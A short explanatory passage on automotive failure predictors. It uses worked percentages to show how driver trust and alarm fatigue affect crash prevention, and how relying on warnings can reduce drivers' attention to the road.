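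A less sensitive predictor can prevent more crashes if drivers respond to its alarms more often. Suppose one predictor catches 86% of failures, but drivers have learned to respond to only half its alarms because many are false. They then respond to 43% of failures. Another predictor catches only 60%, but drivers trust it and respond to 90% of its alarms, so they respond to 54% of failures. Tests that score the predictors without a driver would wrongly rank the first one higher.

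Engineers can program the car to respond to doubtful alarms itself, by slowing slightly or leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, and to warn the driver only when the predictor's score is high. But drivers who come to rely on these warnings may stop watching the road between them. They would then be less prepared for the failures the predictor misses than if they had no predictor.
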